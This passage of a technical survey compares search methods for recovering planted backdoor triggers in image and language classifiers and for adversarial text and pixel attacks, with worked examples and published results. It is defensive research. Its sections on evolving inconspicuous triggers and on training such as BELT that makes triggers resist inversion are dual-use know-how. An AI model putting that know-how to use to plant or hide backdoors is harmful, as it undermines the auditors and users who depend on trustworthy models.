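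The normal settings are 32 images and 10,000 steps, or about 320,000 runs of the network per class. As written, the algorithm also rescores the current trigger at each step, which would double that number. On one GPU, the search for a patch took 66 seconds per class for a CIFAR-10 network and 60 seconds for a traffic-sign transformer. Checking every class would take about 11 minutes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 43 minutes for the 43 traffic signs. Warps and LIRA noise need only 1,000 steps and took less than 18 seconds per class.

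These searches take little computation partly because the triggers are images described by parameters. A small change to a pixel or a warping grid usually has a small effect on the score, so even a random proposal is informative. Many patterns also work, which gives the search many routes to a good one. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give the same explanation for annealing's success in other problems. Each route out of a local optimum may be very unlikely, but the chance of escape becomes substantial with enough routes. In the five-bit example, only six direct routes lead from 11000 to the complete trigger, one for each order of flipping the remaining three bits.

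### The guarantee of convergence

The theorem that guarantees annealing will reach the global optimum after enough steps does not apply to DeBackdoor. Popovic and colleagues also justify annealing by pointing to this guarantee, which they say hill climbing lacks.

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved exactly when annealing on a finite set converges. The result depends on how deep a loss the search may have to accept. For each input that is not a global maximum, take the path to a global maximum that loses the least, and measure how far the score drops below its starting value along the way. Let d be the largest of these drops. It is 2 in the five-bit example, because every path from 11000 to 11111 passes through a margin of 0. The probability that the search is at a global maximum approaches 1 if and only if the temperature approaches zero and

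exp(−d/T(1)) + exp(−d/T(2)) + exp(−d/T(3)) + … = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance that the search escapes the worst local maximum at that step. The search escapes infinitely often if the sum is infinite, but may eventually stop escaping if it is finite. For a temperature of c/log(1 + t) at step t, each term equals 1/(1 + t)^(d/c), so the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d.

A schedule this slow is rarely practical. In the five-bit example, which has only 32 possible inputs, the fastest permitted schedule is T = 2/log(1 + t). It takes about 3,000 steps to reach a temperature of 0.25 and 485 million to reach 0.1.

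DeBackdoor cools much faster. As the number of steps s goes to infinity, its temperature approaches ε/(k + ε), which falls roughly as 1/k. Each term in the sum is then exp(−d/ε) times the one before, so the sum is finite and Hajek's condition fails. The actual search also stops after 10,000 steps, at a temperature of zero, whereas the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps.

The works that Popovic and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. Of the two references for the guarantee, one is about dividing images into regions and the other introduces Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Elsewhere they cite convergence theorems for annealing in continuous spaces, but a search for patches also changes discrete properties such as size and location.

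Even a search that satisfied Hajek's condition would gain little from it, because exhaustive search also finds the optimum of a finite set, as does hill climbing with enough random restarts. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in the known bounds are often larger than the number of possible inputs, so the bounds don't show that annealing is faster than checking every input. The evidence for DeBackdoor is that it worked on the networks in its experiments. If it finds no trigger, the theorem gives no reason to think that none exists.

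Experience with other problems is also mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a large comparison in which annealing found shorter routes for a travelling salesman than repeated local searches that changed two or three links at a time. But it consistently did worse than a specialised algorithm that decides at each step how many links to change. In a problem of dividing a network into two parts, the choice of cooling schedule changed the quality of the solution by up to 10%.

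### Annealing and sampling on text

Researchers have used Metropolis–Hastings on text, but to find adversarial examples rather than planted triggers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, give each sentence a weight equal to

probability of the sentence under a language model × classifier's probability for a wrong label

The first factor favours fluent text and the second favours misclassification. The sampler goes through the words in order and may propose a replacement, insertion or deletion at each one. A language model shortlists 30 words for each proposal, since considering the whole vocabulary would take too many runs of the classifier. A white-box version also uses the gradient to choose the shortlist and makes only replacements.

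Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a genetic algorithm on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, not modern language models.

| Search | Success on IMDB | Classifier runs | Success on SNLI | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
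| Genetic algorithm | 98.7% | 1,428 | 76.8% | 972 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | 98.7% | 1,372 | 86.6% | 682 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 88.6% | 525 |

Using the gradient nearly halved the number of runs on IMDB. The SNLI success rates are less reliable, because some changes alter the correct answer. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second describes him with a device near his mouth. The search changed the second sentence to put the device near his car, and the classifier changed its answer from "implied" to "neutral", which seems right. Volunteers confirmed that almost all of a sample of the IMDB examples were genuine errors, but they did not do the same check for SNLI.

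Two other text attacks adapt the method. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) lets the number of changed words vary during the search, then uses Metropolis–Hastings to make the changes less noticeable. *R&R* (2021), which rewrites whole sentences, leaves out part of the acceptance formula. The search then no longer samples from the target distribution, but it favours high-scoring sentences, which makes the attack more effective. This trade is sensible because an attacker wants one good sentence rather than a representative sample.

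There seems to be no published test of annealing for recovering a planted token trigger. Li and colleagues use greedy accretion, and Popovic and colleagues leave text to future work. With a 58,000-token vocabulary, accretion tests about 5.9 million candidates per class. If an annealing search over three-token phrases made the same number of proposals, choosing the position and new token at random, it would propose each token, such as "seriously", roughly 100 times, or about 34 times in each position. That could be enough to build up "Tell me seriously", since its parts improve the penalised score on their own. But for a trigger whose parts have no effect alone, 5.9 million proposals would cover at most one in 33 million of the possible phrases. Proposals from a gradient or a language model would be more efficient, provided that they included the trigger's tokens.

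The temperature would also need adjusting. DeBackdoor's schedule starts near 1, which is high for a score that can change by at most 1. In Li and colleagues' penalised score with λ = 50, "Effective" is 10.8 worse than "seriously". At T = 1, a search would accept a change from "seriously" to "Effective" only about once in 50,000 proposals, so it would behave almost like hill climbing from the start. A fair comparison with accretion would tune the schedule on backdoors that the defender has planted, then give both methods the same score and the same number of model runs. The comparison should include triggers whose parts score badly, because accretion already finds the others.

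## Genetic algorithms and other population methods

Simulated annealing changes one candidate at a time. A genetic algorithm works on a whole population of candidates and can combine parts of two of them. Each round, or generation, has the same steps:

1. Score every member of the population. This score is the member's fitness.
2. Pick parents at random, giving fitter members a higher chance (selection).
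3. Build a child from parts of two parents (crossover).
4. Make a small random change to the child (mutation).
5. Replace the old population with the children, often keeping the best old member as well.

Mutation flips a bit in a bit string or replaces a token in a token sequence. Uniform crossover copies each position of the child from either parent with equal probability. Any score can serve as fitness, including the margin. POBA-GA, an attack on image classifiers described in *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), uses a probability margin with a penalty for the size of the change.

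### When crossover helps

In the original five-bit example, the parents 11110 and 11011 have trigger bits 110 and 011. Both have the middle trigger bit on, so the child completes the trigger if it inherits the first trigger bit from 11110 and the last from 11011. This happens with probability 1/4. A child with the complete trigger has a margin of 5.

The parents may not last long enough to produce this child. Each has a margin of 0, while the natural optimum 11000 has a margin of 2. If the model has two classes and fitness is the target class's probability, 11000 has a fitness of 0.88 and each parent has 0.50. Selection in proportion to fitness favours 11000 over each parent by a factor of about 1.8 per generation, or about 17 over five generations. A rule that keeps only the few best members would remove the parents immediately.

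Crossover helps when parts of a good input are good on their own. For example, it can turn 10000 and 01000 into 11000 with probability 1/4. Selection tends to keep those two parents because each has a margin of 1, while a string with no bits on has a margin of 0.

Greedy search often succeeds in that case too. Crossover helps more when each useful part takes several changes to build. If one member contains a helpful pair of words and another contains a different pair, crossover can join them in one step. A search that changes one word at a time might have to pass through worse phrases to reach the same combination.

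In text, crossover also greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose two three-token candidates each have two tokens of "Tell me seriously" in the correct positions, and together they have all three. Uniform crossover completes the phrase with probability 1 in 4. A mutation that picks a random position and a random token from a 58,000-token vocabulary would complete either candidate with probability 1 in 174,000. But uniform crossover keeps every token in its position, so if one parent has "seriously" first and the other starts with "Tell me", no child can be "Tell me seriously".

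### Diversity and its cost

Crossover only rearranges tokens that the population already contains. A random population of 60 three-token candidates has 180 tokens, so the chance that "seriously" is among them is about 0.3%. Otherwise, mutation has to introduce it. If each child receives one random new token, "seriously" appears about once in 58,000 children, or once in 970 generations. With the same number of evaluations, accretion could have scored every token in the vocabulary once.

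Selection also reduces diversity. If copies of the best member double in number every generation, they fill a population of 60 in about six generations, and crossover between identical parents produces nothing new. A larger population delays this but needs more model runs per generation. Stronger mutation restores variety but breaks up good candidates.

### Replacing words in a review

Genetic algorithms were first used in this field mainly to attack single inputs. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used black-box access to a classifier's output probabilities to change words in film reviews until its prediction changed. Each member of the population was the original review with some words replaced, and its fitness was the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong label.

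The mutation step is a small greedy search. It picks a word at random, finds up to eight near-synonyms, and uses a language model to keep the four that fit the context best. It then inserts the one that raises the fitness most. With a population of 60 and up to 20 generations, the algorithm runs the classifier up to about 5,000 times per review.

The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one negative review, changes such as "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters" changed the prediction from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. Volunteers still gave the altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time. On SNLI, where the attack could change only one short sentence, it succeeded 70% of the time.

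Applying the mutation step greedily to a single review succeeded only 52% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues take this as evidence that using a population helps, but they do not report giving both methods the same number of classifier runs, so some of the population's advantage may come from trying more replacements.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is a version of the sentence. The algorithm records the best version each particle has reached and the best version found by the whole swarm. A particle moves by copying words from these two versions, mostly from its own best at first and later mostly from the swarm's, so the search narrows over time. Random mutations supply new words.

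In the original continuous form of particle swarm optimization, a particle's velocity is the distance it moves at each step. For words, Zang and colleagues turn the velocity at each position into a probability of copying a recorded word into that position. Their printed formula lowers this probability where the particle's word differs from the recorded ones, but copying has an effect only at those positions, so the signs are probably reversed.

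The table lists attack success rates when all three methods used the same synonym lists. BiLSTM is a recurrent network, BERT is a larger pretrained language model, and SST-2 is a set of short film reviews.

| Search | BiLSTM: IMDB / SST-2 / SNLI | BERT: IMDB / SST-2 / SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2% / 73.3% / 57.7% | 73.0% / 64.6% / 52.7% |
| Genetic | 95.5% / 73.0% / 51.4% | 92.9% / 78.4% / 56.0% |
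| Particle swarm | 98.7% / 79.2% / 61.8% | 96.2% / 80.9% / 62.6% |

The swarm does best in every column, but greedy search beats the genetic algorithm on SNLI against the recurrent network. These figures are more reliable than the rest of the published comparison, which lists the same six figures for two different methods.

The list of permitted words mattered at least as much as the search method. Zang and colleagues also built lists from a dictionary that breaks word meanings into basic units, which gave 11 substitutes per word on SST-2 rather than three. With these longer lists, greedy search fooled the recurrent network 87.7% of the time, a higher rate than swarm search reached with synonyms. But human judges gave the original label to only about 71% of the successful swarm attacks on SST-2, compared with 90% of unaltered reviews, because some of the attacks had changed the sentiment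 itself.

Later work adapted these methods to other kinds of access and constraints. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) needs only the predicted label. It replaces words until the label changes, restores as many original words as it can, and then runs a genetic algorithm. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) selects candidates on several goals at once and uses a neural network to propose words.

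Gradient-guided methods such as GCG have largely replaced evolutionary methods for attackers with white-box access, but black-box attackers still use evolutionary methods. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that needs only the model's logits.

### Changing one pixel

*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used differential evolution, a population method for lists of numbers. Each candidate consists of a pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A 32×32 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes. The search keeps 400 candidates for up to 100 generations, so it tests at most about 40,000 of them.

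Standard differential evolution makes a child by taking one candidate and adding a fraction of the difference between two others. The steps are large when the population is spread out and shrink as it converges. The formula printed by Su and colleagues has a plus sign where the minus sign should be. This must be a misprint, because adding the two candidates would typically put the new coordinates near or beyond the edge of the image. Their version omits crossover. Each child competes only with the parent at the same position in the population, so one strong candidate cannot quickly replace all the others.

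On a modified version of CIFAR-10 that contained noisy and distorted images, changing one pixel switched the label to a wrong class for 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network. On the original CIFAR-10, using only images the network had classified correctly, the range was 23% to 35%. Forcing a particular wrong class worked only 4% to 6% of the time.

In the noisy set, the search needed 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per image on average. Random search also had success rates of 50% and 42% on two of the three networks, but only 16% on the third, compared with 64% for differential evolution. The size of this advantage is uncertain because Su and colleagues describe 100 random attempts per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations for both methods in another.

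Differential evolution does not work directly on tokens. Subtracting one pixel position from another gives a meaningful distance, but token numbers are arbitrary labels, so their differences are not useful. The method would have to search over embeddings and then convert the result back to tokens.

### B3D: updating a distribution

Two black-box backdoor detectors also learn from batches of random candidates, but neither is a genetic algorithm. B3D, from *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021), tries to reconstruct the trigger from clean images and the model's confidence scores. It uses natural evolution strategies, which keep a probability distribution over candidates instead of the candidates themselves. The search draws a batch from the distribution, scores each candidate, and adjusts the distribution to make high-scoring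 candidates more likely.

The five-bit example shows how this differs from selecting individual strings. Suppose the distribution switches each bit on independently, and each trigger bit is on with probability q. Raising the probability of one trigger bit changes the average margin at a rate of

−1 + 6q²

The bit always subtracts 1 from the score, and it also adds 6 when both other trigger bits are on, which happens with probability q². At q = 0.5 the rate is +0.5, so the distribution moves towards the trigger even though most strings with one or two trigger bits score badly. When q is below about 0.41, the rate is negative and the distribution moves away from the trigger.

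The method works on this example because random strings often contain the complete trigger. For a three-token trigger of the same kind, with all 58,000 tokens equally likely, q² would be about 1 in 3.4 billion, so the distribution would move away from the trigger.

### AEVA: estimating a gradient from labels

AEVA, by Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, needs only the predicted label. For each possible target class, it works as follows:

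1. Blend a clean image from another class with an image of the target class until the network is about to change its label.
2. Add small random perturbations and record which of them produce the target label.
3. Average the perturbations, counting those that produce the target label as positive and the others as negative. The result estimates the gradient.
4. Use such estimates to find a perturbation that produces the target label while keeping its total size small.
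5. Measure the peak, the share of the whole perturbation that falls on its largest entry.

If the class has a small patch backdoor, the perturbation should concentrate in the patch area and have a high peak. AEVA uses the random samples only to estimate a slope for one image, so there is no selection or crossover among them. It also bases its result on the shape of the perturbation and does not need to recover a working trigger.

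Guo and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the perturbation concentrates entirely on the trigger area as the number of poisoned examples goes to infinity. But in that limit the model's weights on all other pixels go to zero, so it could no longer classify ordinary images. A model with a real backdoor still can, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

In those experiments, 47% of the peaks for backdoored classes fell within the range for ordinary ones. AEVA therefore keeps the highest peak from many images. If the images were independent, the peaks from six of them would all fall within the ordinary range only 1% of the time. For each class it tests, AEVA adds up the highest peaks over the other classes, then applies an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's.

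AEVA correctly identified 91.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 95.4% of clean ones. On TinyImageNet the figures were 96.7% and 99.2%. White-box detectors had similar results in the same experiments. However, Guo and colleagues needed other clean and backdoored networks to choose AEVA's detection threshold.

AEVA fails when the trigger is large or when the attack targets many classes. Guo and colleagues argue that an attack with a faint trigger covering the whole image is detectable anyway, because small random noise changed the label of 68% of normal images in such networks, compared with 0.2% in clean ones. Popovic and colleagues, whose DeBackdoor method outperformed AEVA and B3D, point out that those two methods focus on patches and assume that one trigger sends every input to the same class.

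Using only labels takes many queries. With ten classes, 40 images per class and 200 perturbations per estimate, one gradient step for every image and target takes 720,000 queries. AEVA also depends on blending images and making tiny changes to them, and neither operation has a direct counterpart in text.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

With access to the weights, a population search can use gradients to choose its mutations. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, do this in Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which searches for readable text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. Each member of the population has its own value of λ and maximises

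activation − λ × average surprise per token

where the surprise is high for tokens that the language model finds improbable. A member with a low λ can become gibberish with a very high activation, while one with a high λ has to stay fluent. Together the members trace out the trade-off, so nobody has to choose λ in advance.

The main experiments used eight members and 12-token prompts. In each step, every member produces 32 children, each made by replacing one token with another from a gradient-based shortlist. For each λ, the algorithm then selects the best of all 256 children, even if it has already selected the same child for another λ. Forcing diversity by requiring eight different children performed substantially worse. The algorithm does not use crossover, and with one member and λ = 0 it is identical to GCG.

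Thompson and colleagues found that both algorithms often get stuck. Every 30 steps, EPO therefore keeps one member, chosen with a random λ, and rebuilds the population from it. Even so, the maximum activations from 60 runs on the same neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One reason runs get stuck is that some words are made of two tokens, and changing either token alone can make the text much less fluent, even if changing both would improve it. A full run of 300 steps scores 76,800 prompts, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for a model with 12 billion parameters.

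One of their objectives is the logit margin of a chosen next token. When that token was "dog", they had to ban prompts containing the word, because the search otherwise often repeated it. Several of the best remaining prompts began with "canine". A blacklist of praise words has the same problem, because the search can use related words that aren't on the list.

The two extensions in *ContextBench* (2025) make larger changes to the prompts, as Cardoso and colleagues explain. One uses a language model to write new variations of the current prompts. The other freezes the most strongly activating tokens and regenerates the text around them. Either could replace both tokens of a two-token word at once.

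For trigger inversion, the same design could replace the fluency penalty with Li and colleagues' penalty for intrinsic features. Each member of the population would give the penalty a different weight, so the defender would not have to choose a single weight. There seems to be no published test of this.

### Evolving triggers and recovering them

Recent work on backdoors uses evolutionary algorithms mostly to design triggers. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes one method that evolves effective, inconspicuous trigger patterns, and another that chooses the values and positions of triggers for network-traffic classifiers. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses selection, crossover and mutation to pick rare words as triggers for image generators.

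An attacker has an easier search than a defender, because the attacker can choose any trigger that works well and then train the model to respond to it. Little published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use evolutionary search to recover a planted trigger. *ContextBench* comes close, since its tasks include finding text that elicits a given behaviour. In ordinary software, the tool ROSA finds backdoor triggers by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports growing interest in doing the same for neural networks.

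The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. A diverse population could in principle help by holding partial versions of several triggers at once, provided that selection did not fill it with copies of one.

A genetic algorithm searching for a trigger needs partial triggers to score well, and an attacker can make this less likely. Hwang and Seok describe BELT, a training method that makes a model less likely to respond to near-variants of its trigger while keeping the trigger itself effective. Parents that each contain most of such a trigger would score little better than random text, so selection would barely favor them.

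## Continuous relaxation and projection back to valid inputs

The text searches described so far score only actual token sequences, even when they use a gradient to propose the next one. A relaxation replaces each discrete choice with continuous variables, so gradient ascent can also move through points between valid inputs. The search must then convert its result into a valid input, and any resulting drop in score is called the rounding gap.

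### Bits as numbers between 0 and 1

The simplest relaxation lets each bit take any value from 0 to 1. With step size η, each update is

x ← clip(x + η × gradient of the score)

where clip replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. There are two common ways back to a string of bits. Thresholding switches on every bit above 0.5. Random rounding switches each bit on with a probability equal to its value, so (0.9, 0.2) becomes 10 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The search can round the same point many times and keep the best string.

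Malware detectors often represent a program as a list of bits, one for each feature it may have. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used rounding on such features in 2018. Changing a 1 to a 0 still gives a valid list of bits, but removing that feature may stop the program from working. If the search may only add features, it has to keep every original 1 at 1, both during the ascent and when it rounds.

In the five-bit example, relaxation makes the trigger harder to find. Let s be the sum of the three trigger bits. While s is below 2, the slope in each trigger bit is −1, so gradient ascent lowers all three to 0 and ends at 11000. When s is above 2, the slope is +5 and the search ends at 11111. The region where s exceeds 2 is a corner of the unit cube with a sixth of its volume, so gradient ascent from a uniformly random start finds the trigger with probability 1/6. Steepest ascent on actual bits finds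 it from half of all starts.

The difference grows with the length of the trigger. For k trigger bits, suppose they contribute

−s + w·max(0, s − (k − 1))

to the margin, with w above k so that the complete trigger is better than none of it. Gradient ascent then needs a start with s above k − 1, which has probability 1/k!. Steepest ascent needs at least k − 1 trigger bits on, which has probability (k + 1)/2^k.

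| Trigger bits | Gradient ascent on relaxed bits | Steepest ascent on bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1.1% |

Steepest ascent does better because, when one trigger bit is missing, it scores the completed trigger, while the gradient gives only the slope at the current point. Starting every bit at 0.5 always fails for three trigger bits because s is then 1.5.

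### Tokens as probability vectors

A token is a choice among thousands of options, so its relaxation is a probability vector p with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entries are at least 0 and add up to 1. In place of a token's embedding, the network receives the weighted average

p_1 × e_1 + p_2 × e_2 + … + p_V × e_V

where e_j is the embedding of token j and V is the size of the vocabulary. If p is one-hot, this is the embedding of an actual token.

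The set of all such vectors is called the simplex. A gradient step usually leaves it, so the search needs a projection, which subtracts the same number from every entry and replaces negative results with 0. It chooses the number that makes the entries add up to 1. Suppose a three-token vector is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (3, 3, −3) and the step size is 0.1. The step leads to (0.8, 0.6, −0.1), which adds up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry would restore the sum but leave the third at −0.2, so the projection sets that entry to 0 and considers only the other two. They add up to 1.4, so it subtracts 0.2 from each:

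(0.8, 0.6, −0.1) → (0.6, 0.4, 0)

This is the nearest point on the simplex. Clipping the negative entry and rescaling the rest would give about (0.57, 0.43, 0), which is slightly farther away.

Many methods avoid the projection by computing p as the softmax of unrestricted numbers z and taking gradient steps on z. The entries of p always add up to 1. But a softmax never gives an exact 0, so the search can only approach an actual token, whereas projection onto the simplex can reach one.

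The search can return to a valid input by taking the token with the largest entry at each position, which turns (0.6, 0.4, 0) into the first token. It can also sample each token according to the probabilities in p.

### Free embedding vectors

The search can also leave out the vocabulary and adjust the embedding itself:

e ← e + η × gradient of the score

Optimizing an embedding vector e directly involves fewer variables than optimizing the weights of a mixture of tokens. GPT-2 small, for example, has 50,257 tokens, but each embedding has only 768 numbers. The usual way to get back to a valid input is to choose the token whose embedding is nearest to e, by Euclidean distance or some other measure. However, e need not be a mixture of token embeddings, so it can move far from anything the network received in training.

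Moving through the space between tokens can find a better swap than the linear estimate does, as the earlier example of a misranked swap shows. The linear estimate ranked token A, at (3, 0), highest, although swapping it in lowers the margin. Gradient ascent in small steps from (0, 0) follows the same slope but stops near (1, 0), where the margin starts to fall. Projecting that point to the nearest token gives B, which raises the margin by 2. The search still misses C, the best replacement.

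### A mixture that scores better than any token

Gradient ascent may also find an excellent point that corresponds to no good input. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin at embedding (e1, e2) is

6·min(e1, e2)

Each of the two tokens has a margin of 0. Their even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), has a margin of 3, the highest on the simplex. Taking the largest entry, sampling, and choosing the nearest token all return one of the two tokens, so the margin drops back to 0 and the rounding gap is 3.

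The two failures have opposite causes. Here the network scores the mixture higher than the average of the tokens in it, so the relaxed score is high even though no valid input is good. In the five-bit example, the mixture's score is lower than the average. With all three trigger bits at 0.5, the trigger term is 6·max(0, 1.5 − 2) = 0. If we instead switch each bit on with probability 0.5, the trigger is complete in one string out of eight and the term averages 0.75. The relaxed score therefore misses the good input that completes the trigger.

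A search could avoid both errors by maximising the average score of randomly rounded inputs instead of the score of the relaxed point. Some rounded input always scores at least as high as this average. In the two-token example the average is 0 everywhere, so the mixture scores no higher than either token. In the five-bit example with every bit at 0.5, increasing the average moves the search towards the trigger, as the calculation for B3D showed. For real networks, however, nobody can compute the average exactly, and random samples rarely contain a complete long trigger.

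Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, found rounding gaps in trained language models. When they optimised token probabilities without further restrictions, the loss became extremely small for both a backdoored film-review classifier and a clean one, so the loss could not be used to tell them apart. They explain that a network is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined. They also tried ASCC, which adds a penalty to push mixtures towards single tokens. On a backdoored question-answering model, its loss fell quickly at first but ended high once the penalty had forced the search to choose actual tokens. These are individual examples, but they show the same gap as the two-token calculation.

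### Sampling almost-discrete inputs: GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, a method for optimising the average objective over sampled inputs. GBDA learns a table of numbers θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. The softmax of a row gives the probability of each token at that position.

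Choosing a token at random is a discrete operation with no useful gradient. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smoothed version of that choice. For each token j it draws a random number g_j from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes

p_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / sum over v of exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

The token with the largest θ_j + g_j is an exact sample from the softmax of θ. At a low temperature T, p is almost one-hot on that token. At a higher temperature, p is a mixture of tokens, which gives smoother gradients but makes p less like a real input.

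In the two-token example, suppose both tokens have the same θ. Without the random numbers, the relaxed margin is 3. With them, it averages 1.5 at T = 1 and about 0.2 at T = 0.1, which is close to the true value of 0. The random numbers make most samples favour one of the tokens, so the search can't easily rely on an even mixture.

Guo and colleagues used GBDA to change individual texts so that a classifier misclassifies them. They start with θ at 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for every other token. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, a value of 12 gives each original token a probability of about 84%. The search takes 100 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, and averages over ten samples at each step.

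The loss pushes the wrong class's logit above the correct class's by a margin κ, set to 3, 5 or 10. A margin above zero means the label can still change even if part of the margin is lost when the search returns to real tokens. Two penalties keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. In a report about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union, the search with the fluency penalty replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union", and the classifier changed its label from "World" to "Business". Without the penalty, the search also changed the label but produced fragments such as "accessrage".

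Because the relaxed loss is an approximation, some samples fail to fool the classifier even after a successful optimisation. GBDA therefore draws up to 100 texts from the final distribution and stops at the first that succeeds. On AG News, a set of news articles, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Accuracy fell below 10% for nearly all the other models and datasets.

Those results give little information about the size of the rounding gap, because 100 samples would be enough to produce the drop on AG News even if each sample independently fooled BERT with a probability of only 3.6%. Still, repeated sampling is a sensible remedy when checking a sample takes little compute. A defender could test 100 candidate triggers on 50 reviews each in a total of 5,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the 2.9 million needed for one accretion scan.

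Even a sample of real tokens may not be a valid input, because the tokenizer may split the resulting text into different tokens. Wallace and colleagues had to tokenize their triggers again for the same reason. In one case, GBDA produced the tokens "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues calculated all their accuracies after converting the text back to tokens.

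*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes GBDA as a possible method for finding triggers. Basic GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, so a defender would have to fix the trigger's length in advance.

### Lowering the temperature and going back: DBS

Shen and colleagues designed their method, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), specifically for trigger inversion. It looks for a sequence of ten tokens that sends about 20 clean examples to a given class. Each position is a mixture of the whole vocabulary, with weights

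p_j = exp(w_j/λ) / sum over v of exp(w_v/λ)

where λ is a temperature. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Li and colleagues' penalised score.) For three tokens with w = (2, 1, 0), the weights are about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at λ = 2, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) at λ = 1 and (0.98, 0.02, 0.0003) at λ = 0.25.

A low temperature brings the result close to actual tokens, but it also makes the loss change abruptly, so the search is more likely to get stuck. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals:

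1. If the loss is below a fixed bound, DBS halves λ.
2. Otherwise, it multiplies λ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds large random numbers to all the weights w.
3. Whenever every position has settled on a single token and the loss is below the bound, it records the result as a candidate trigger.

For example, λ may fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the loss then exceeds the bound, λ rises to 0.625, and the search continues from a different point.

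Unlike simulated annealing, DBS lowers the temperature only after the search reaches a low loss. It can do this because the best achievable loss is roughly known, which is rare in optimisation problems. The attacker trained the model to respond reliably to the trigger, so the trigger's loss must be close to zero. Shen and colleagues conclude that a result with a much higher loss must be a local optimum, and that the search should backtrack.

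They also argue that the true trigger remains a global optimum at every temperature. This is roughly right for their loss, which cannot go below zero, but a mixture may have an equally low loss. Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily remove such a mixture. In the two-token example, equal weights w give (0.5, 0.5) at any temperature. At a low temperature, however, even a small difference between the weights gives an almost pure token, so random disturbances are more likely to push the search off the mixture.

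Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,500 models from the TrojAI programme, about half of which had backdoors. The models classified the sentiment of reviews, recognised names in text, or answered questions. The table lists detection accuracy on the test sets, with the average time per model in brackets. The gradient-guided search is from Wallace and colleagues, and the genetic algorithm is from Alzantot and colleagues.

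| Search | Sentiment | Name recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 95.4% (202 s) | 91.6% (599 s) | 90.5% (532 s) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 85.4% (251 s) | 89.7% (718 s) | 78.3% (613 s) |
| ASCC | 76.6% (209 s) | 68.6% (640 s) | 69.5% (563 s) |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.8% (1,736 s) | 63.8% (3,720 s) | 66.7% (4,310 s) |

Both parts of the schedule seem to matter. In a smaller test with 40 models per task, removing the temperature changes caused many false alarms, as one would expect if the search relied on mixtures. Without the steps back to a higher temperature, DBS missed many backdoors.

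Shen and colleagues set the detection threshold using a quarter of the models in each training set, and they knew which of these were backdoored. A defender with a single suspect model has no such set to use. Shen and colleagues also do not report how often DBS recovers the planted trigger. Li and colleagues criticise this omission and later test recovery themselves. However, training 60 backdoored models to ignore the sequences DBS found reduced the average attack success rate to between 3% and 9%, depending on the task.

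The SOS attack adds correctly labelled training texts that contain only part of the trigger, which makes the trigger more like the conjunctive one in the five-bit example. DBS still classified 87.5% of 40 models correctly, but with a threshold of 1 instead of the 0.3 used for two other advanced attacks. It is unclear how a defender would choose the threshold. The repair was also less effective, leaving an average attack success rate of 26%. Partial triggers therefore seem to help relaxed searches too, though DBS does not depend entirely on them.

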